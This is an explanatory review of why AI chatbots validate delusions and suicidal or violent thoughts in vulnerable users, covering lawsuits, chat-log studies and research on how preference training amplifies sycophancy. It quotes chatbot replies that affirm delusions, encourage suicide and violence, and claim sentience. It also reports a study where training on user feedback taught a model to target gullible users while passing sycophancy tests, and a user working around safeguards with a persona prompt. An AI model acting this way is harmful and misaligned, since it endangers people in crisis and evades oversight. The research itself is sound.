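# Why chatbots validate vulnerable users: competing causal explanations

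## What went wrong in the crisis cases, and four explanations

Many people now use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for company and emotional support as well as for work. Over the past few years, psychiatrists, reporters and lawyers have described conversations in which a chatbot agreed with a user who was losing touch with reality, or with one who wanted to die, instead of questioning the belief or directing the person to help. Researchers disagree about why chatbots do this and how much it affects what happens to the person afterwards.

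*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who spent a sleepless night chatting with ChatGPT and became convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Chatbots can agree with despair in the same way. In transcripts quoted in the BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me*, ChatGPT left it to a user named Viktoria to decide whether to die and added, "If you choose death, I'm with you - till the end, without judging." It gave her no emergency contacts and did not recommend professional help.

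Nobody has a reliable count of such conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who report emotional harm from AI, and press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026. One concerns a 15-year-old's conversations between January and April of that year, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Those conversations continued after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model in many earlier cases, in February, a date given in Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026). The claims in a complaint are still allegations, even where it quotes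 real messages.

### Acknowledging a feeling and endorsing a belief

Validation is a reply that affirms what the user believes, feels or plans. Much of it is harmless and some of it helps. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which coded the messages of 19 users who reported harm, cites clinical evidence that talking about suicidal thoughts can do patients good. It distinguishes replies that acknowledge the distress behind such thoughts from replies that help a person act on them. Validation becomes a failure when it affirms a delusion (in psychiatry, a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not shift) or a reason for self-harm. When ChatGPT told the bereaved woman that she was at the edge of something, it affirmed that there was something to find. It could have affirmed her grief instead by telling her that she must miss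 her brother terribly.

The distinction is not always that clear. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for his parents, recounts that he told ChatGPT that "life is meaningless" and that it answered that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". The reply can be read generously as acknowledging his mood, but a teenager in despair could as easily have taken it as agreement that life is meaningless.

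Researchers therefore try to score the two things separately. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, use a published test named ELEPHANT, in which a second AI model checks each piece of advice for emotional validation, for avoidance of direct guidance, and for acceptance of the user's premise where a challenge was possible. A reply can pass on one count and fail on another: it can comfort someone and still dispute what they believe. (ELEPHANT reserves the word "validation" for the emotional part, which is narrower than the sense above.)

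Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or sound judgment. This tendency is visible over many conversations, whereas validation occurs in a single reply. A model with no general tendency to flatter could still validate a delusion, for example if a user had set up a role-play. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, the excessive protection of the user's self-image. This can occur even where no fact is in dispute, as when someone asks whether they behaved badly in a family quarrel.

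A delusional spiral is a run of conversations in which delusional statements by the user and the chatbot build on each other. Chandra and colleagues, who study spirals mathematically, define the term only by the user's growing confidence in something false as the conversation goes on. They call the spiral catastrophic once the user is confident enough that she might act on the belief, a threshold they set at 99% in their simulations.

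### How a chatbot is made, and what it reads

Most current chatbots go through at least three stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage plausibly, such as a forum complaint with a forum reply, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning, also known as instruction tuning, continues the same text-prediction training on written examples of prompts with good replies.

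Preference training instead uses people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts what raters will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected replies. With either method, anything that influences the raters' choices can also influence how the chatbot replies.

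In an ordinary conversation, the model's parameters stay fixed and only the input changes from one message to the next. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), named after the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people, describes what that input contains. It includes the user's latest message, the conversation so far, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that usually comes from the developer and that some products let users adapt. Many products also add a memory store with details about the user from earlier chats.

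The model generates its reply from all of this, including its own earlier replies. Once a chatbot has written that a door is waiting for someone to knock, that sentence is part of the conversation, and the next reply has to follow on from it. The model has no other information about the person, so it cannot detect that a user has gone two nights without sleep unless something in the text indicates it.

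### The four explanations

The approval explanation attributes the problem to preference training. People like to hear that they are right, so raters reward agreement, and the chatbot learns to validate users whether or not this serves them in the long run. Dohnány and colleagues argue this, and Chandra and colleagues take it as their starting point. The Raine complaint makes a harsher allegation, that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" to keep a teenager engaged. But raters doing their honest best could produce the same behavior without anyone intending to keep users engaged.

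Supporters of the imitation explanation place the cause earlier, in the text the model learned from. Human writing is full of consolation, encouragement, and stories in which an outlandish belief turns out to be true, and a model that has learned to continue text will continue these too. Yang and colleagues argue that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which would shift responsibility from users' preferences to developers' choice of training text. Their claim is about when the habit forms, and it leaves open which texts produce it.

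The steering explanation is that the user's own messages, settings and framing drew out the chatbot's reply. Chatbots adapt their manner, and even the character they play, to the conversation. The woman whom Pierre and colleagues treated had pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother and had encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". OpenAI makes a related legal argument in its Raine case court filing, where it lists "misuse" and "unauthorized use" among the possible causes of the death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. That is a defendant's argument about responsibility, but a user can steer a chatbot without knowing it and without being at fault.

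The selection explanation starts from the number of users. OpenAI estimates that each week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts that at about 1.35 million of 900 million users. In a group that large, some people will come to harm whatever a chatbot writes to them. Those already at risk may also use it most, and the public hears only of the most striking cases. OpenAI argues partly along these lines about Adam Raine. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it says that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT" and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it.

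### Two questions that are easy to run together

Approval, imitation and steering all explain why the chatbot said what it said. Selection instead concerns whether the reply changed what happened to the user, and whether the known cases are typical of what happens when people in trouble talk to chatbots. So all four explanations can be true of the same case. Training on approval and on supportive text may both have made a model quick to agree, the user may have pushed it further, and the illness may have been leading to a crisis anyway.

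Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges in a lawsuit reported by Reuters that he repeatedly told ChatGPT about his medication, and that it still affirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ and later encouraged his wish to die. If his allegations are true, his diagnosis helps to explain why he was in danger, but not why a chatbot that had the diagnosis in its input replied as it did. Nor does the diagnosis show that the replies made no difference.

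Both sides in the Raine case confuse why ChatGPT replied as it did with whether its replies changed the outcome. OpenAI responds to a complaint about what ChatGPT wrote by citing the boy's earlier history, which bears only on the second question. It adds that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that the suit quotes his chats selectively. The family's lawyer, speaking to PolitiFact, responded by citing what ChatGPT wrote in its last exchanges with him. Those messages are strong evidence that the chatbot failed, but they cannot establish on their own that he would have lived without them.

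The evidence is also hard to interpret because a person's illness shapes their messages, which in turn shape the chatbot's replies. A worsening illness can therefore produce both more alarming replies and a worse outcome, and the two would rise together in a chat log even if the replies had no effect on the outcome.

### What it means to call something a cause

A workable definition of "cause" for both questions is counterfactual, meaning that a factor caused a result if changing that factor alone would have changed the result. Preference training caused a reply if the same model without that training would have answered the same conversation differently. Similarly, a reply caused a crisis if a different reply would have prevented the crisis, delayed it or made it milder. Researchers can test claims about the causes of replies fairly directly by giving the same conversation to several models,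 but they can't test claims about the causes of a crisis this way because they can't observe what would have happened to the same person after a different reply.

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations between a chatbot and an ideally rational user who updates her beliefs on whatever it tells her and does not suspect it of flattery. In each round, the chatbot either reports a true fact picked at random or, with a set probability, makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the claim is false. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. The user almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood when the chatbot never flattered her, but she did in half of the conversations when it always flattered her. Only the flattery differed between settings, so within the model flattery is a cause of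 the spiral. It is unclear how far this applies to real users, because the simulated user has no illness or sleep loss and hears from nobody but the chatbot.

A counterfactual also has to specify what replaces the factor. Lines wants a court to make ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm automatically, so his alternative is a conversation that stops. A psychiatrist might imagine a chatbot that continues the conversation and gently disputes the belief, and a sceptic might imagine no chatbot at all. The same reply could look harmful compared with the psychiatrist's alternative but make no difference compared with the sceptic's.

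When a chatbot's behavior and a user's condition interact to cause crises, the percentages due to each need not add up to 100. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly risk of a crisis is 1% for people with neither a vulnerability to psychosis nor a validating chatbot, 2% for people with just one of these, and 10% for people with both. For people with both, replacing the chatbot with one that challenges them would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, preventing 80% of the crises. Removing the vulnerability would also prevent 80%. These shares add up to 160% because most of the crises required both factors and so count once under each.

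The causes' shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose supportive text in the training data and raters' approval would each have been enough to make a model agreeable. Removing either one alone would change nothing, so each would get a share of zero, although together they account for all of the agreeableness. This could well be the case. A developer who corrected only the preference data might then see no improvement and wrongly conclude that raters' preferences could never have produced the problem.

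## What the chat logs of harmed users show

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 users in cases of reported psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, a much fuller record than lawsuits or news stories provide, since those usually quote a few messages from conversations that went on for months. Many of the users came from the Human Line Project's support group, and some had already appeared in press stories. One died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

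The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Two users account for almost half of all the messages, and the log of the more active of the two averages about 200 messages a day over 583 days, counting both sides. Where the logs record the model, GPT-4o accounts for 81% of the messages and GPT-5 for 11.8%, so the results mostly describe GPT-4o. Eight users' logs do not show the model. GPT-5 also flattered users and endorsed delusions, but the researchers had too little data to say whether it did so more or less often than GPT-4o.

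### How the researchers labelled the messages

Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes, labels for things a message can do, such as claiming to have feelings. Eighteen apply to the chatbot's messages and ten to the user's. A language model read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly the message fitted a code. The message counted as fitting the code if its score reached a set cutoff.

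To check these labels, seven of the researchers reviewed 560 messages without seeing the model's decisions, and three of them judged each message. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was .566 between the model and the human majority, and .613 among the researchers, who often disagreed about what counts as delusional or grandiose. Most of the model's errors were false positives. It missed only 8 of the 191 labels the human majority assigned, but the majority rejected 116 of the model's 299 labels.

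Some codes were much more reliable than others. The table below gives the rates for six of them and how many of the model's labels the human majority confirmed in the test. Each rate is an average across users, so the two heaviest users don't dominate it.

| What the message does | Average rate | Labels confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises, encourages or reassures the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
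| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said (reflective summary) | 36.3% of chatbot messages | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

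The rate for sentience claims looks reliable, but the rate for grand significance is much less so. If people confirmed only 4 in 13 of the grand significance labels throughout the logs, the true rate would be closer to 12% than 37.5%. But thirteen messages are too few to justify that correction, and the human raters often disagreed about this code. When the researchers reviewed a disputed reflective summary, they thought the model might have been right and the raters wrong.

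More than 70% of chatbot messages carried at least one sycophancy code, a figure that appears both in the paper and in the authors' later summary. It covers a lot of ordinary encouragement. "Great idea" counts, and so does reassuring someone who is upset. (Moore and colleagues call the reflective summary the most common of these codes, but their own table puts praise and encouragement well ahead.)

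Averages across users can also hide how concentrated a behavior is. On average, chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages to each user. But message counts in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which fits a statistical model of mutual influence to the same logs, imply a rate of about 22% when all the chatbot messages are pooled. Romance evidently made up a large part of a few very heavy users' chats and was much rarer in the others'.

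### What the patterns suggest about causes

Reflective summaries resemble the way counsellors often restate what a client has said, with openings like "it sounds like", to show they have understood. A model that had learned supportive talk from text would do the same, which fits the imitation explanation. But people enjoy feeling understood, so raters may also have rewarded the habit.

A counsellor can say "it sounds like you feel watched" without agreeing that anyone is watching. The chatbots' summaries were often less careful about this distinction. When one user described a magnetic energy system, the chatbot replied that the user had essentially outlined a way to store magnetic energy in a stable plasma arc. The reply is phrased as a reflective summary, but it implies that the device would work.

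Grandiosity is harder to trace to counselling. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP", and another compared a user to Einstein after the user claimed to have invented faster-than-light travel. Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often rephrased and extended what the user had said, then called the user unique and the idea momentous. A model could have learned to do this from raters who like flattery, or from science fiction or sales copy, where people regularly make world-changing discoveries.

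The researchers think training is part of the cause. In their view, AI has been programmed to please and to validate (Stanford University, 2026). Nobody can test this from the logs, because they contain no conversations with a version of the same model that had no preference training.

The clearest evidence of a user steering the chatbot comes from one who engaged it in sexual role-play. The user asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into one conversation after another, revising it along the way. But the chatbot also helped build the persona, since it wrote the first version of the message and later told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

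Other users asked the chatbot to play a prophet or to disregard reality, but many people in such cases seem not to have planned this. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. They often started with practical tasks, such as productivity or creative work, and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. Some developed romantic attachments they had not set out to form.

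Steering does not explain one log in Moore and colleagues' collection well. During discussions of AI sentience, the user cited articles and the opinions of personal contacts as evidence against it. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress. If the chatbot had been following the user's latest messages, it should have become more doubtful about AI sentience. Simple agreement does not explain the reply well either. The reply reads more like the next scene of a conspiracy story, although the user also believed that the chatbot was being tormented, which may have started the story.

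Claims of sentience appeared in every log but one, and every user at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. These claims often accompanied romance. Compared with the logs as a whole, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user did, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The chatbot may have been responding directly to the user. But both sides keep producing these kinds of messages in a romantic role-play, while the logs as a whole include conversations about physics or careers, so part of the increase may only reflect the kind of conversation it was.

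The paper gives two different counts of users who expressed romantic interest, 19 and 15. The lower count is safer because it matches its table, in which 15 users had at least five such messages. The labelling method is so prone to false alarms that one or two flagged messages do not mean much.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read every user message that the language model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. Then they looked at how the chatbot responded within the next three messages. A response could fall into more than one category.

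| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

According to the paper's main text, the chatbot encouraged violence after 17% of violent messages, but a figure caption and the authors' later summary both give 33.3%. The 17% looks like a slip, since it is also the rounded share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence.

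One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her. It added that if he still wanted to burn them after that, he should "do it with her beside you". The chatbot accepted both the delusion and the plan, which goes well beyond acknowledging his anger.

The chatbots acknowledged suicidal and violent feelings about equally often, but discouraged suicide far more often than violence. Developers may have trained them more thoroughly on suicide. If so, specific safety training can partly overcome a general tendency to agree. The gap could also come from differences between a handful of users. Only three users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones, so a third of the violent cases may come from a few long conversations.

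The labels on the replies are also less certain, because the hand check covered only the users' messages. In the 560-message test, people confirmed 3 of 10 labels for facilitating violence and 3 of 10 for facilitating self-harm, so the true rates of encouragement could be well below 33.3% and 9.9%. Even so, the quoted reply shows that the failure occurred, and at least one such reply went to a man who was talking about killing people.

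### What the logs leave out

Everyone in the sample had reported harm or been the subject of a report. People who had similar conversations and came to no harm had little reason to contact a support group or a journalist. The researchers also knew only what users mentioned about their mental health, so the logs cannot show who was already ill when the conversations began.

The study also had no comparison group, so we cannot tell from these logs whether chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter everyone else. A novelist discussing a plot with ChatGPT might receive just as much praise. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that several of their codes describe things that happen in harmless conversations, and they advise against using the codes to pick out delusional ones.

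*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) applies automatic detectors for risky chatbot behavior to chatbot replies in the harmed users' logs and to 10,066 chatbot messages from WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. But most of the harmed users talked to GPT-4o. The comparison cannot show whether a difference between the two sets comes from the model, the topic or the user.

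Conversation length poses a similar problem. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This doesn't establish that romance keeps people talking, because they compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations. Halfway through a 20-message conversation, 10 messages remain, while halfway through a 1,000-message one, 500 remain. They would therefore find the same pattern if romance tended to appear in conversations that were long for some other reason. The researchers accept that romance and claims of sentience could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

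The analyzed logs are also incomplete, which can hide how users steered the chatbot. ChatGPT lets users regenerate a reply, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, and its export file keeps these alternatives as branches. The researchers had to choose one branch of each conversation to analyze. If a user regenerated a sceptical reply until an encouraging one appeared, the analyzed version would look as if the chatbot had encouraged them at once. The researchers also left out hidden parts of the input, such as system messages.

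### Later studies of the same users

Several newer papers appear to confirm these findings but use chat logs from the same people. Mehta and colleagues analyze the same 19 users and report the same counts of delusional messages, 27,677 from users and 59,822 from chatbots. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) give other models conversation histories from 18 users in the same collection and reuse the original codes, labelling instructions and cutoffs. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* takes 6,237 replies from that release.

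These papers use the data to study new questions, and some of their findings are valuable. But they cannot show that the original patterns hold for other people. If the 19 users are unusual, or if the language model labels too many messages as delusional, that bias can carry over into the later results.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes a broader sample of 185 written reports of harm, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Some people could have taken part in both studies. Raters found delusions in 102 of the reports, most often a belief that the AI was conscious, which also appears throughout the 19 logs. In 50 of those 102 reports, they found that the chatbot had validated the delusion. In the other 52, the chatbot may not have validated it, or the person writing may not have mentioned it.

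## Preference training: how rewarding approval increases agreement

Researchers cannot use the chat logs to test the approval explanation, so they have studied the training itself. They look at which replies raters choose, which replies reward models score highly, and how a chatbot changes as developers train it toward higher scores.

Preference training can introduce a bias toward agreement when raters choose between two replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. One reply says the user is basically right, and the other corrects them. A rater who knows the answer will probably choose the correction, but one who doesn't may choose the friendlier reply, and one who shares the misconception may choose the reply that agrees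 with them. The developer records which reply the rater chose, but not why.

The developer fits a reward model to many such choices using a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two replies' scores into the chance that a rater prefers one to the other. Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a reply that scores one unit higher has about a 73% chance. If raters chose agreeable replies a little more often than the replies' other qualities would explain, the scores that best fit their choices will include a small bonus for agreeing. Once the developer trains the chatbot toward high scores, this bonus also affects its replies to prompts that no rater saw.

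### What raters reward

Much of the early evidence for the approval explanation comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Ajeya Cotra and others had already suggested that training on human approval might produce flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the rating data. They first confirmed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta behaved sycophantically. When a user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, the assistants' accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

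The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or friendly they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred when the other features stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chance of being preferred.

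These effects were small. A single feature changed the chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, so a reply that matched the user's beliefs would win at most about 56% of comparisons with an otherwise equal reply. Together, the 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit the statistical model, about as many as a far larger reward model did. The list therefore seems unlikely to have missed a much stronger preference, although GPT-4 may have mislabelled some features.

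Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to compare persuasive replies that agreed with the user against two kinds of correction. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above a bare contradiction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model rewards agreement itself, because a reply like "that doesn't seem right to me" is a poor answer even when it is true. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly preferred the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

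Questions of fact differ from the conversations in the crisis cases, where people often wanted comfort or advice. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to those conversations by testing social sycophancy. It compared 11 models' replies to 3,027 requests for advice with replies written by people. It also checked whether raters reward social sycophancy, using pairs of replies to 1,445 advice requests from three public preference datasets.

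| What the reply does | Chatbots' replies | People's replies | Replies raters preferred | Replies raters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotions | 72% | 22% | 38% | 33% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% | 58% | 54% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% | 18% | 19% |

The two halves of the table use different prompts, so only the gaps within each half are meaningful. Raters preferred emotional validation and vagueness by small but statistically significant margins. If whether one reply validated was independent of whether the other did, a validating reply would have beaten a non-validating one about 55% of the time, close to the 56% from Anthropic's data. In 10,000 pairs from the dataset that Sharma and colleagues also used, the gaps were in the same direction (5% against 4% for validation, and 47% against 41% for avoiding guidance).

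Raters did not reward accepting the user's framing in either dataset, though this was the measured behavior closest to validating delusions. On this evidence, raters' choices help explain chatbots' comforting manner but not their acceptance of false premises. However, OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on quite different data, and a reward model could still generalize from comfort to agreement.

Cheng and colleagues also found what looks more like a tendency to agree with whoever is asking. They took 1,591 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's side. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude and Gemini and 68% for one of the Llama models, so training choices evidently matter a great deal, though the comparison doesn't show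 which ones.

### How a small preference grows

A 56% win rate sounds too small to produce a chatbot that calls its users geniuses. Shapira and colleagues work out how much training can enlarge such a preference. Developers usually have the training algorithm raise the reward while penalizing the model for moving too far from the version it started from. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between the two, each reply's new probability follows a simple rule:

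P(reply after training) = P(reply before training) × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β is the strength of the training, or how much weight it gives to reward relative to staying close to the starting model. For each prompt, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting model has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

The rule implies that training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the starting model's agreeing replies have a higher average weight, exp(β × reward), than its correcting replies. If every agreeing reply receives the same bonus over every correcting reply, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β × bonus).

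Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, agreement earns one extra unit of reward, and β is 2. The starting odds of agreement are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Training multiplies them by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises them to about 3.2, so the model now agrees 76% of the time. The table shows the results for other starting points, and for the smaller bonus of 0.24 units that a 56% win rate implies.

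| Agreement before training | After, with a bonus of 1 unit | After, with a bonus of 0.24 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 13% | 3% |
| 30% | 76% | 41% |
| 90% | 99% | 94% |

Preference training therefore amplifies tendencies the model already has from earlier stages. It can't reward a reply that the model never writes, and a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs changes much less than one that often does. This makes approval and imitation hard to separate as rival explanations, because the same reward produces very different chatbots from different starting models. The result depends just as much on β. With the smaller bonus, β would have to be about 8 to raise agreement from 30% to 76%.

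Repeated training can make agreement common even in a model that rarely agrees at first. If a developer repeated the training with the same one-unit bonus, each time starting from the previous version, agreement would rise from 2% to 13%, then 53%, then 89%.

When training is weak (β close to zero), agreement rises if agreeing replies have a higher *average* reward than correcting ones, because the weight exp(β × reward) is then almost exactly 1 + β × reward. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap. With β at 0.1 and a gap of one unit, agreement rises from 30% to about 32%.

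With stronger training, the average score can be a poor guide to whether agreement will rise, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. Agreeing replies have a much higher average score. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 39% when β is 0.5, but falls to about 1% when β is 2, because the rare high-scoring corrections then get most of the weight. Similarly, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores could make a model more sycophantic under strong training even if corrections score higher on average.

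### From raters' choices to the reward

The mean reward gap comes from the raters. For every pairing of an agreeing reply with a correcting one, Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, the average of these log-odds equals the mean reward gap. If the choices don't fit Bradley-Terry exactly, the gap is still positive as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

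A reward model can favor correction on average even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so alarming that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average. Something like this could happen with crisis conversations if raters mildly like reassurance but are horrified by replies that encourage someone to act on a delusion.

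Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement, using test questions published by Sharma and colleagues. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged an answer the chatbot had already given. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones and scored them with three publicly available reward models. The correcting replies had the higher average score for most prompts, but the agreeing replies had the higher average for roughly 30% to 40%, a share that was similar for all three models.

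They next checked whether the gap predicted the effect of optimizing for the score. They had a different model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

The 30% to 40% figure is rough. Shapira and colleagues produced the two kinds of reply by instructing the chatbot either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the agreeing replies may also have been warmer or more confident. They acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to this style. Also, not every prompt contained a false belief. One example asks for the chatbot's favorite color and suggests blue.

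Because the gap differs between prompts, preference training can increase one kind of sycophancy and reduce another. Sharma and colleagues had already seen this with Claude 2. During its reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies repeated such mistakes less often and were less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user had suggested. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, as the formula requires, since in it training multiplies tendencies the model already has.

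### From brief ratings to people in crisis

Applying these findings to someone in a delusional spiral means assuming that raters' mild preferences carry over to people and conversations unlike the ones they rated. The crowd-workers who judged replies about misconceptions did not hold those misconceptions, and Sharma and colleagues expected this to make their judgments more reliable. A woman who believes that her dead brother left a digital self behind might well prefer a chatbot that agrees with her, but a developer who relies on paid raters never collects her preference. The reward model scores replies to her based on what strangers liked in other conversations.

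Those strangers might have judged her conversation sensibly. If a man said he was Jesus Christ, most people would probably prefer a reply that gently expressed doubt to one that agreed. If the training data contained many such comparisons, preference training could make a chatbot less likely to validate delusions. If it contained very few, the reward model might still favor agreement slightly, as it had learned to do on ordinary questions. None of these experiments tested reward models on conversations with people who were actually delusional or suicidal.

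Conversation length also matters, and here the formula makes the approval explanation more plausible. The starting model's chance of agreeing can change as messages build up. Suppose it would accept a strange belief 2% of the time in a new conversation, but 30% of the time after weeks of role-play. The same one-unit bonus would raise agreement by 11 percentage points in the new conversation and by 46 in the old one. A user's steering and the developer's preference training can therefore reinforce each other, and testing only short conversations would underestimate the effect of the training. This assumes that the reward model gives the same bonus in both cases, which nobody has shown for conversations that long.

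### When users do the rating

The gap between raters and users disappears if developers train on users' own ratings, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this makes sycophancy worse because people who rate answers to their own questions tend to favor answers that match what they already believe.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, provide the most direct evidence of what such training could do to vulnerable people. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to take drugs, steal or become violent, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them to act on it. The original model almost never did, but after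 a few rounds of training it encouraged them readily and even gave advice on how to go ahead.

Not every real user would reward such replies, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% came across as independent and rewarded good advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It gave opposite replies to two messages that differed only in the user's character. The result also held with other differences between the two groups, so it did not depend on an explicit statement that someone was gullible.

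The model trained with 2% of such users scored no worse than the original on standard sycophancy tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem. This kind of training can therefore produce a chatbot that doesn't obviously flatter users in general but still validates the people most likely to be harmed by it.

Before each round of training, the researchers also had a second model remove conversations that it judged harmful. This often reduced the harm, but in the therapy setting the chatbot could still learn to encourage dangerous behavior from borderline replies that passed the filter. Rewarding apparently harmless validation can therefore teach a chatbot to validate users in plainly harmful ways.

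The experiment does not measure how many real users would give such ratings, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to give them. Each therapy conversation was a single exchange, and none involved delusions. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make the problem worse.

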